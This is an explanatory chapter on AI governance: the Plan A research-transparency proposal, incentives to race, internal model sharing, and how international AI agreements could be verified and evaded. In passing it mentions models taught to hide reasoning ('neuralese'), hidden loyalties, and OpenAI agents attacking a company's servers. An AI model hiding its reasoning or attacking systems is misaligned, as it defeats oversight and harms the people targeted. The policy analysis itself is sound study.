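In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency", in place of AI projects "hoarding their secrets".

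Under the plan, companies could train models and run experiments only in research data centres. They would still own and operate these centres, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese monitors made sure every company logged its work. Customers would use finished models in separate data centres that ran only approved models. The research campuses would sort their information into three databases.

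| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Model weights, models' internal activity, some training data and some training settings | No human, including the company's own researchers |
| Internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and models' written reasoning | People working on the campus |
| Public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the campus | Everyone |

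Suppose an academic suspects that Alder's new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning. The academic could ask an AI system on the campus to search the internal database and write a report. When the report left the campus, a copy would go into the public database, so Birch and everyone else could read it. The academic could also buy computing time in the research centre and run experiments on partly trained versions of Alder's model, with the same access as Alder's staff.

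To protect the weights, the plan would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for the bandwidth in a continuous auction. A million lines of code, at 50 characters a line, would take less than a minute to send. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 23 days if a thief used the whole connection, and more than six years if the thief hid them in 1 per cent of the traffic. Algorithms would therefore become public almost immediately, while stealing a model would be slow and hard to conceal. The weights would still have to reach the customers' data centres through a much faster connection, which would need its own protection.

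To allow some privacy, the plan would let companies offer ordinary services, such as chatbots, without keeping records of conversations, but only with models behind the frontier. They would have to log the use of AI in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. AI systems that did AI research would run on the research campuses, under the tightest controls.

Open research would give outsiders far more than any access they can negotiate today. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee who ran the organisation's assessment of four companies explains that METR had to justify each question in advance by connecting it to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend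 of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anybody knew of an unlocked door. With open research, outsiders could follow up on things they had not known to ask about. Researchers at rival companies, who may be the best qualified to spot a breach, could also report one as it happened.

### What happens to the prize

The AI Futures Project argues that open research would remove much of the reason to race, because a company's main advantage over its competitors is its algorithms. Suppose a company spends $300 million discovering a new training method, which earns it an extra $50 million a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the company earns an extra $600 million and makes a $300 million profit on the research. If rivals can read the code immediately and need only two months to adapt it, the company earns an extra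 $100 million and loses $200 million overall.

The group's example is "neuralese", a way for a model to reason in numbers that people cannot read instead of in text. Many researchers think it would be bad for safety, but each company has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was seriously trying, and it would know that competitors could soon copy anything it discovered. Under confidential government audits, a company that discovered a good version could still keep it from rivals, and would have a reason to persuade officials that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

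Some of the incentive would survive. Bostrom noted that copying takes time and effort, so the originator has a short monopoly even if it publishes everything. In the example, the research becomes profitable again if rivals need more than six months to copy it. He also noted that an inventor may own something that the invention makes more valuable. A mining company with a new technique can profit from its own ore even if competitors copy the technique. Similarly, an AI company with far more chips than anyone else could still profit from an algorithm that everyone can read, and companies might compete harder for chips instead. Plan A tries to prevent this by also limiting the growth of computing power.

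Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objects that compulsory disclosure would weaken property rights and the incentive to discover new algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees about the incentive, but in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* it calls this effect "a feature, not a bug". An algorithm can't be withdrawn once it is known, so the group would rather have progress come from larger training runs, which governments can more easily control. It and Krier therefore disagree less about how companies would respond than about whether slower research is desirable. Anyone who thinks the danger is modest, or that people learn to make technology safe mainly by developing it, will see the lost research as a drawback.

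### Who else would learn the algorithms

The AI Futures Project also considered two more secretive versions of its scheme.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Can work from anywhere | Work on a secure campus but can come and go | Stay on the campus and cannot send messages out |
| What leaves the campus | Almost everything except weights and some data | Weights for customers' data centres, approved reports, and whatever researchers remember | Weights for customers' data centres |
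| Who can check a company's case that a model is safe | Anyone | Insiders, and outsiders as far as redactions allow | Insiders only |
| Guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |

The percentages are guesses, which the group calls very rough. Its members acknowledge that they are not security experts and invite people who are to make their own forecasts. The percentages still show how the group expects secrets to escape. Even under total transparency, about a third of progress stays inside, because some of it is large datasets rather than ideas. Putting researchers behind a security barrier and redacting reports lowers the share that escapes by only 20 percentage points, because people who leave remember what they have learned. Shutting the researchers in lowers it by another 33 points, but few talented people would accept such conditions, and the public would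 have to trust a small number of insiders and auditors.

The group prefers the version that reveals the most to competitors because it fears poor regulation more than secret projects. If only a few officials see the research, they have to rely on company employees to explain it, and those employees have an interest in light rules. Publishing the research would let independent scientists find mistakes that the companies and officials missed.

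The main drawback is that a covert project could read everything that others share without contributing anything of its own. In a reply below Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the people behind the plan said the team expected a covert project to have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. The team put the chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken by then at about 50 per cent.

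A thirtyfold disadvantage may not last long if algorithms keep improving. At the rate of improvement that Mertens and colleagues measured, a covert project that could copy every new method would reach the old frontier in about three years. Reaching that level is much easier than matching top experts at everything, but the estimate shows how heavily the plan relies on slowing the discovery of algorithms as well as publishing them. A review of the plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls the transparency a great goal only if governments can suppress covert projects, and says the arguments that they can do so depend too much on uncertain guesses about computing power. Publication also cannot be undone, so if the agreement failed after five years, every country and company would start the new race with the same algorithms, which is the close contest that Bostrom described.

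The plan addresses Bostrom's concern as long as its limits hold, because governments would set the pace for everyone and nobody would need a lead to be careful. Without those limits, total research transparency would be dangerous to adopt. If a law made companies publish their algorithms but let them train models as fast as they liked, the leader would lose its chance to pause and every competitor would be free to continue.

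### Other objections to open research

Total transparency might discourage some safety research, because a company could no longer keep an embarrassing result private or show it only to an auditor. The AI Futures Project concedes that this could encourage "safety theater", or work done mainly to look good. The problem would be smaller than with ordinary model reports, because outsiders could buy computing time and run potentially embarrassing tests themselves. But the company's own engineers might stop looking for problems, even though they often know best where to find them.

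Open research might also reveal less about a model than supporters hope. Krier complained that the group behind the plan presented it as friendly to open-source AI even though it would ban the release of weights. The group replied that training code and data are far easier for people to understand than weights, and that weights are easier for criminals to misuse, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes much less computing than training a new one. A reader who preferred access to the weights responded that auditors already have good techniques for examining them, and that training data reveals little about how a model will behave on a new task. One of the group then admitted that the reply had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would be in the sealed database, where only AI systems could inspect it. Someone looking for a hidden loyalty in a model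 might therefore have to trust another model's search of the data.

Transparency also does not by itself stop dangerous research. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Scientists everywhere notice and argue about the risks, and eventually the American and Chinese presidents bargain over a ban. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes except pressure between governments. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had deliberately left this open, would welcome a better idea, and thought that public evidence would help even if governments had to improvise. 1a3orn also worries that once most work depends on AI, monitoring its use so widely would let governments see nearly everything people do.

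The companies that would lose the most also have the most influence. The METR employee acknowledges that the scheme would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects governments to settle for something more limited based on outside auditing. Plan A does not depend on total research transparency, and it accepts that filtered transparency would be easier to achieve. But filtered transparency would do much less to remove the reward for getting ahead, because a company could keep more of its discoveries from competitors.

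### Letting rivals use internal models

Plan A also lists smaller near-term steps, including limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to everyone else. 1a3orn, a critic of most of the plan, supports this step. A separate idea, internal model transparency, would remove the gap between competitors by requiring a company that starts using a model internally to serve the same model to researchers at rival companies. Unlike a report to a regulator about internal use, this would give rivals access to the model itself, though not to its weights or the methods behind it.

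Companies want each other's tools. In August 2025, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool. Supporters of internal model transparency think wanting better tools than competitors is a central reason for automating AI research, since a company with the best research model can use it to overtake its rivals in every other field.

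Suppose Alder is better at building AI systems that write code and run experiments, while Birch has better data about scientific work. Both want to sell a model to scientists. The quality of each company's science model equals the company's data score, 3 for Alder and 4 for Birch, doubled if the company can use an automated research model. Building the research model costs 4, and the company with the better science model wins a market worth 10.

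| Who builds a research model | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Birch wins, 4 to 3 | Birch wins, 4 to 3 |
| Only Alder | Alder wins, 6 to 4 | Birch wins, 8 to 6 |
| Only Birch | Birch wins, 8 to 3 | Birch wins, 8 to 6 |
| Both | Birch wins, 8 to 6 | Birch wins, 8 to 6 |

Without sharing, Alder can turn a loss into a profit of 6 by building the research model, as long as Birch does not build one. If Birch expects this, it has to build its own to stay ahead, so both have reasons to automate research. With sharing, Alder would pay 4 and still lose, because Birch would use Alder's model on better data. Birch wins anyway, so it has no reason to build one either. Each company would do better to spend its money on something it does not have to share, such as data.

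The conclusion depends on the market being worth 10 no matter how good the winning product is. If scientists would pay 15 for a science model that was twice as good, Birch would gain 5 by building a research model for 4, so it would build one even though it had to share. Companies also earn a great deal by selling coding models. Internal model transparency would therefore weaken one motive for automating research but leave the others in place.

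### Faster or slower overall?

If companies kept automating research despite having to share their models, sharing would speed up the whole field. Suppose five companies each produce one unit of research a month, and one of them builds a model that doubles its output. Without sharing, the five produce six units. With sharing, they all double their output and produce ten. But if the duty to share led the company not to build the model, they would produce only five. In this example, sharing slows the field on average only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping the model from being built. At exactly 80 per cent, expected output is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 units, the same as without sharing.

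That test is less demanding if the other companies would soon have built their own research models. If all five would have doubled their output without sharing, they would have produced ten units anyway, and sharing could only slow them down. The test is more demanding when one company is far ahead, because sharing its model gives the others a large boost and keeps companies in the race that might otherwise have dropped out. Supporters of internal model transparency accept that it would probably speed up progress at first, and that a slowdown is harder to arrange among many companies than among a few.

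Bostrom's argument about leads also applies here, and Plan A's answer to it is unavailable. Alder might have used a better research model to get six months ahead and then spent those months on safety. If Birch had the same model, Alder would have less time to spare, and no government limit would hold Birch back. Bostrom also warned that developers who use the same code may build the same flaw into all their systems. Similarly, if five companies used one model to help train their next generation, a hidden fault in it could affect all five.

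On the other hand, more people would have a chance to find the fault. Safety teams at Anthropic or Google DeepMind could have tested the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and so could METR if the rule included trusted evaluators. They might have noticed problems that OpenAI had missed. But a rule that made companies share a model as soon as they started using it would also mean that an untested model was used in more places. Giving evaluators access before rival researchers would be safer, although the delay would return part of the advantage to the developer.

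### Weakened models and high prices

A company that had to help its competitors would have an incentive to help them badly. Alder could serve Birch a smaller model under the same name, but an inspector could detect this by comparing the two sets of weights. It would be harder to detect if Alder served identical weights but limited the computing power for each task, giving Birch worse results. Alder's staff might also have better instructions and software for using the model. To detect such differences, an inspector would have to give the same tasks to Alder's internal model and Birch's version, and Alder might recognise the test.

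Alder could also set a price that nobody would pay. A regulator could require it to charge rivals no more than the cost of running the model plus a fixed margin, but someone would then have to check Alder's costs. Even a fair price would not guarantee access, because chips are scarce. If Alder had to reserve half of its research chips for competitors, the rule would directly slow Alder's own work, and if it reserved very few, its rivals would spend most of their time waiting. The law would therefore need to set a minimum amount of access as well as a maximum price.

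Rivals could abuse the access in turn. Birch could train its own model on the answers it got from Alder's, and might need only a few months of access to build a good imitation. Contracts could forbid this, but Alder would need to monitor Birch's queries to enforce the ban, and would then learn what Birch was working on.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies counted as competitors. A short list would strengthen the largest companies against newcomers, while a long one would give more people access to models that their developers had not judged safe to release. A purely American law would not cover Chinese companies, which could keep automating their research while American companies gave up part of their lead. Supporters think China might accept a reciprocal version, because the rule helps whoever is behind. But each country would then have to make sure the other was not keeping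 a better model to itself.

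## Transparency between rival states

American laws have little power over a company that trains and sells its models only in China. Opponents therefore argue that disclosure rules put domestic developers at a disadvantage. Their objection combines three claims: that the rules slow domestic companies, that published material helps foreign rivals, and that rival governments will not require the same of their own developers. Any of these could be true without the others.

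### Does disclosure give away a national lead?

Fear of slowing domestic companies has already influenced legislators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists had apparently reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that "strict safety rules would hand America's AI edge to China". It adds that the Chinese government backed away from stricter safety proposals in the same period, amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Each country's reluctance to regulate thus gave the other a reason to avoid regulation.

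That argument was about strict rules, and disclosure alone takes little work. By the Commerce Department's estimate, its proposed reports on training runs would have required only two or three full-time employees across all the covered companies. A duty to wait for approval causes much more delay. If an American company is four months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, a one-month licensing review uses up a quarter of the lead, while filing the results of a finished test uses almost none of it. Some rules also bind foreign companies. A Chinese developer that offers a model in the European Union has the same duties there as an American one.

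Whether published material helps rivals depends on what it contains. A foreign developer would learn very little from a safety framework about how to train a better model, but a detailed account of a training method might save it months. Foreign companies can also learn without any disclosure, as Anthropic says MiniMax did by collecting Claude's answers. Confidential filing keeps sensitive details unpublished, but it also puts several companies' secrets in one government office, which would attract foreign intelligence services. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive records at the company and keeping no copies.

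Sceptics of reciprocity draw mainly on the history of arms control. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that American negotiators call stability, which would make meaningful agreements impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the more modest point that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are open to a deal. By contrast, an analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the American and Russian experience found that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. All three sources concern weapons, but AI differs in that private companies build it and sell it to the public.

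Chinese developers disclose a good deal, but not the same things as American developers. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gave the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the chip-hours used, which the leading American companies now usually keep secret. DeepSeek also released the weights. The report did not include tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, though another Chinese developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), joined the voluntary Seoul commitments on assessing risks.

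China has its own compulsory filings. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessments mainly cover political content, discrimination and privacy. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not their test results. An American company can therefore learn quite a lot about how capable a Chinese model is and how its developer trained it, but much less about how carefully the developer handled severe risks. Sharing more about precautions against severe risks and less about capabilities and training would do more to calm a race.

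A domestic transparency law can be worthwhile even if China never adopts one. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company's servers, and earlier warning would have helped regardless of China's rules. Reciprocity matters far more for an agreement to slow down, since a country that kept to it alone could lose its lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

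### How much an inspector may learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides richer. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival win a war.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. If the first state cheats, its secret effort succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*. The deal creates a surplus *S* compared with its collapse, success would bring the cheater a gain *G*, and trying costs *k*. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state will keep its promise if

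[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

The transparency requirement is the minimum share of secret efforts that inspections must catch, among those that have not yet succeeded. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the requirement is one third. It rises to 87.5 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent.

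The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If that maximum is reached when inspections catch 60 per cent of attempts to cheat, an agreement with the slower cheater is possible at any detection rate between 33 and 60 per cent. No level of inspection works for the faster cheater, so the two states arm. Better training algorithms could rule out an AI agreement in the same way, because a secret project would need fewer chips and less time.

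Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could therefore never reassure the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Together with the Cold War, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They make it hard to blame distrust alone, though they do not prove that the trade-off caused every failure.

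The trade-off is worst when the limited activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. AI training meets some of these conditions. A data centre that trains a model looks much like one that serves customers, and the machines that hold evidence of what a company did also hold the code that makes it competitive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Trained inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by physical measurement, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for detecting that an AI system will cause harm. This seriously hinders agreements about how models behave. Agreements about computing power are more promising because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity.

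### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre with 30,000 H100 chips. At the training speed assumed earlier, these chips would reach the threshold in 96 days. The operator declares that over the past 144 days the chips spent 48 days on training, enough to reach half the threshold, and 96 days serving customers. The inspectors want to know whether the chips secretly continued training for 48 of those 96 days, which would have brought the run to the threshold.

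| What inspectors examine | What it shows about the run | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The site had time to reach the limit | The company's computing power |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips were busy | The company's working schedule |
| Hashes of the data moving through the network | Nothing yet, but they can later prove that records are genuine | Very little |
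| Code, data and model weights | What the chips were doing | Nearly everything a rival would want |
| Military computers in the next room | Nothing | Military secrets |

The chip count and electricity records can't settle the question, because the chips could have been used for either task. Full access to the code would settle it, but would also reveal the company's methods to Chinese developers. An acceptable inspection has to reveal more than the chip count and electricity records but less than the full code.

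*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check what a company's computers were used for without revealing its models. Monitored devices in the network calculate hashes of the traffic, like those Anthropic published for its unpatched software flaws. The company keeps the data and later takes the portion from selected periods to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Software that both have examined confirms that the data match the hashes, checks the computation, and releases only the result. The inspectors would learn, for instance, that a given hour was spent on customer service, but not which model answered or how it worked.

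The inspectors would need to check only a few hours. To reach the limit, the company must have trained during half of the time it declared as customer service. If they pick five of the declared hours at random, the chance that all five were really spent on customer service is 1 in 32, so they would catch the company about 97 per cent of the time. Checking a single hour would catch it half the time, which is more than the one-in-three chance required for the slower cheater above.

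The calculation assumes that the company cannot make an hour of training look like an hour of serving customers. One of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list is fake code and data designed to pass this sort of partial check. Shared buildings are another difficulty. If an intelligence agency used the same chips, a randomly chosen hour might contain its work, and the government would probably refuse the inspection. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment even before any treaty exists.

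The choice of inspectors also affects how much a state exposes. AMC Insights (2026) uses a dataset of past agreements to distinguish between inspection by the states themselves (the most common arrangement), by a new treaty body, and by an existing organisation. It recommends a mixture for AI. An international inspector would be less likely than a Chinese one to take home a company's secrets, but each government would have to trust the international body's staff.

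### Which checks are ready

The tools for such an inspection are at very different stages of development. Samar Ansari, who rated twenty of them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers physical inspection possible today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A registry of chips and software that locates a chip by timing its replies to several dozen servers both need engineering but no new science. The reply times limit how far the chip can be from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. One estimate is that setting up and running the location system would cost under $1 million over several years.

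Records that prove what a chip computed are much further off. Ansari found no working prototype of a cryptographic proof of training. The secure mode on current Nvidia chips can verify the code a chip runs, but it did not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. A mechanism for counting operations inside the chip would take an estimated five and a half to eight years, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

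Devices outside the chip may be ready sooner, because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce some within months. However, they judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, and would need about five years of serious effort before they could. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the single link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so inspectors would have raw evidence without having to trust every chip.

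*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a first demonstration, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack thinks this approach is good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about chips and external devices. They think the oldest methods are closest to ready: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. IFP wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show which newer methods work.

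These measures do not work on a data centre that the inspectors do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. Very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

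Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the data center shrinks. The four full proposals in the review ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a lower limit means that a smaller hidden data center could violate the ban.

| Hidden H100 chips | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
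| 10,000 | Cooling plant unusual for a building of that size | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9½ months |

A site small enough to escape satellite detection would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a shipping container of chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a year. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improve, because smaller runs could then produce the same dangerous ability. The figure of 10,000 chips also comes from a single public study, in which software that examined satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may detect sites that the software would miss, but a state that deliberately hides a site may still evade them. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule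 out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Can a leading state promise restraint?

Inspections show what a country is doing now, but its rivals may be more afraid of what it will do once it is far ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that expected to become helpless might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. This danger exists as long as the rival believes AI could make one country that dominant, and Patell and Guest do not assume the belief is true.

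Most ordinary signals of good intentions fail here. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rivals and lose 10 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and break it. Giving up 10 in advance to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive leader would accept that loss to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise may be weak evidence of what the next will do.

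A large deposit would be more convincing. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more than domination, and a country powerful enough to dominate might take the chips back. States could also build AI systems that cannot or will not help to attack other states. Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that no secret system existed without the restriction, which would again require ruling out hidden data centres.

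Some reassurances might alarm a rival. Patell and Guest suggest changing the secrecy rules for weapons derived from AI so that more of Congress would oversee them, but they note that rivals could take the announcement as a sign that such weapons were close, which would intensify the competition. A company faces a similar problem when its safety warning reveals to competitors that it is ahead.

They conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate if rivals are certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible if rivals are unsure. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of being crushed. If it is certain that the United States will become dominant, it will hold back only if it sees at most a 10 per cent chance that the United States would abuse that position. If it puts the chance of American dominance at 40 per cent, it can tolerate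 a 25 per cent chance of abuse, and modest measures might be enough to reassure it to that degree. A leading state therefore has a reason to keep its rivals unsure how far ahead it is, which conflicts with openness about capabilities.

### Secrecy and theft in simulated races

Players have acted out this rivalry in a simulation game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard version, two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, and they can keep either secret.

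Secrecy protected the players poorly. The theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events in all the games. Theft mattered most when one bloc led in hacking and the other in AI, which happened surprisingly often towards the end. A successful theft could then reverse the race within a single turn. Openness did not calm the players either. When all research was public, the companies almost always advanced as fast as they could. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, having learned of the leader's project sometimes from public research and sometimes by spying.

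Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. No team postponed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

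These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked in AI or were training to, so they may have expected a race and played accordingly. The games show how theft can undo a policy of secrecy, but they are weak evidence of how often real governments would steal or cheat. They cannot test how well inspections work, because the facilitators decided how much harder a verification scheme made it to cheat.
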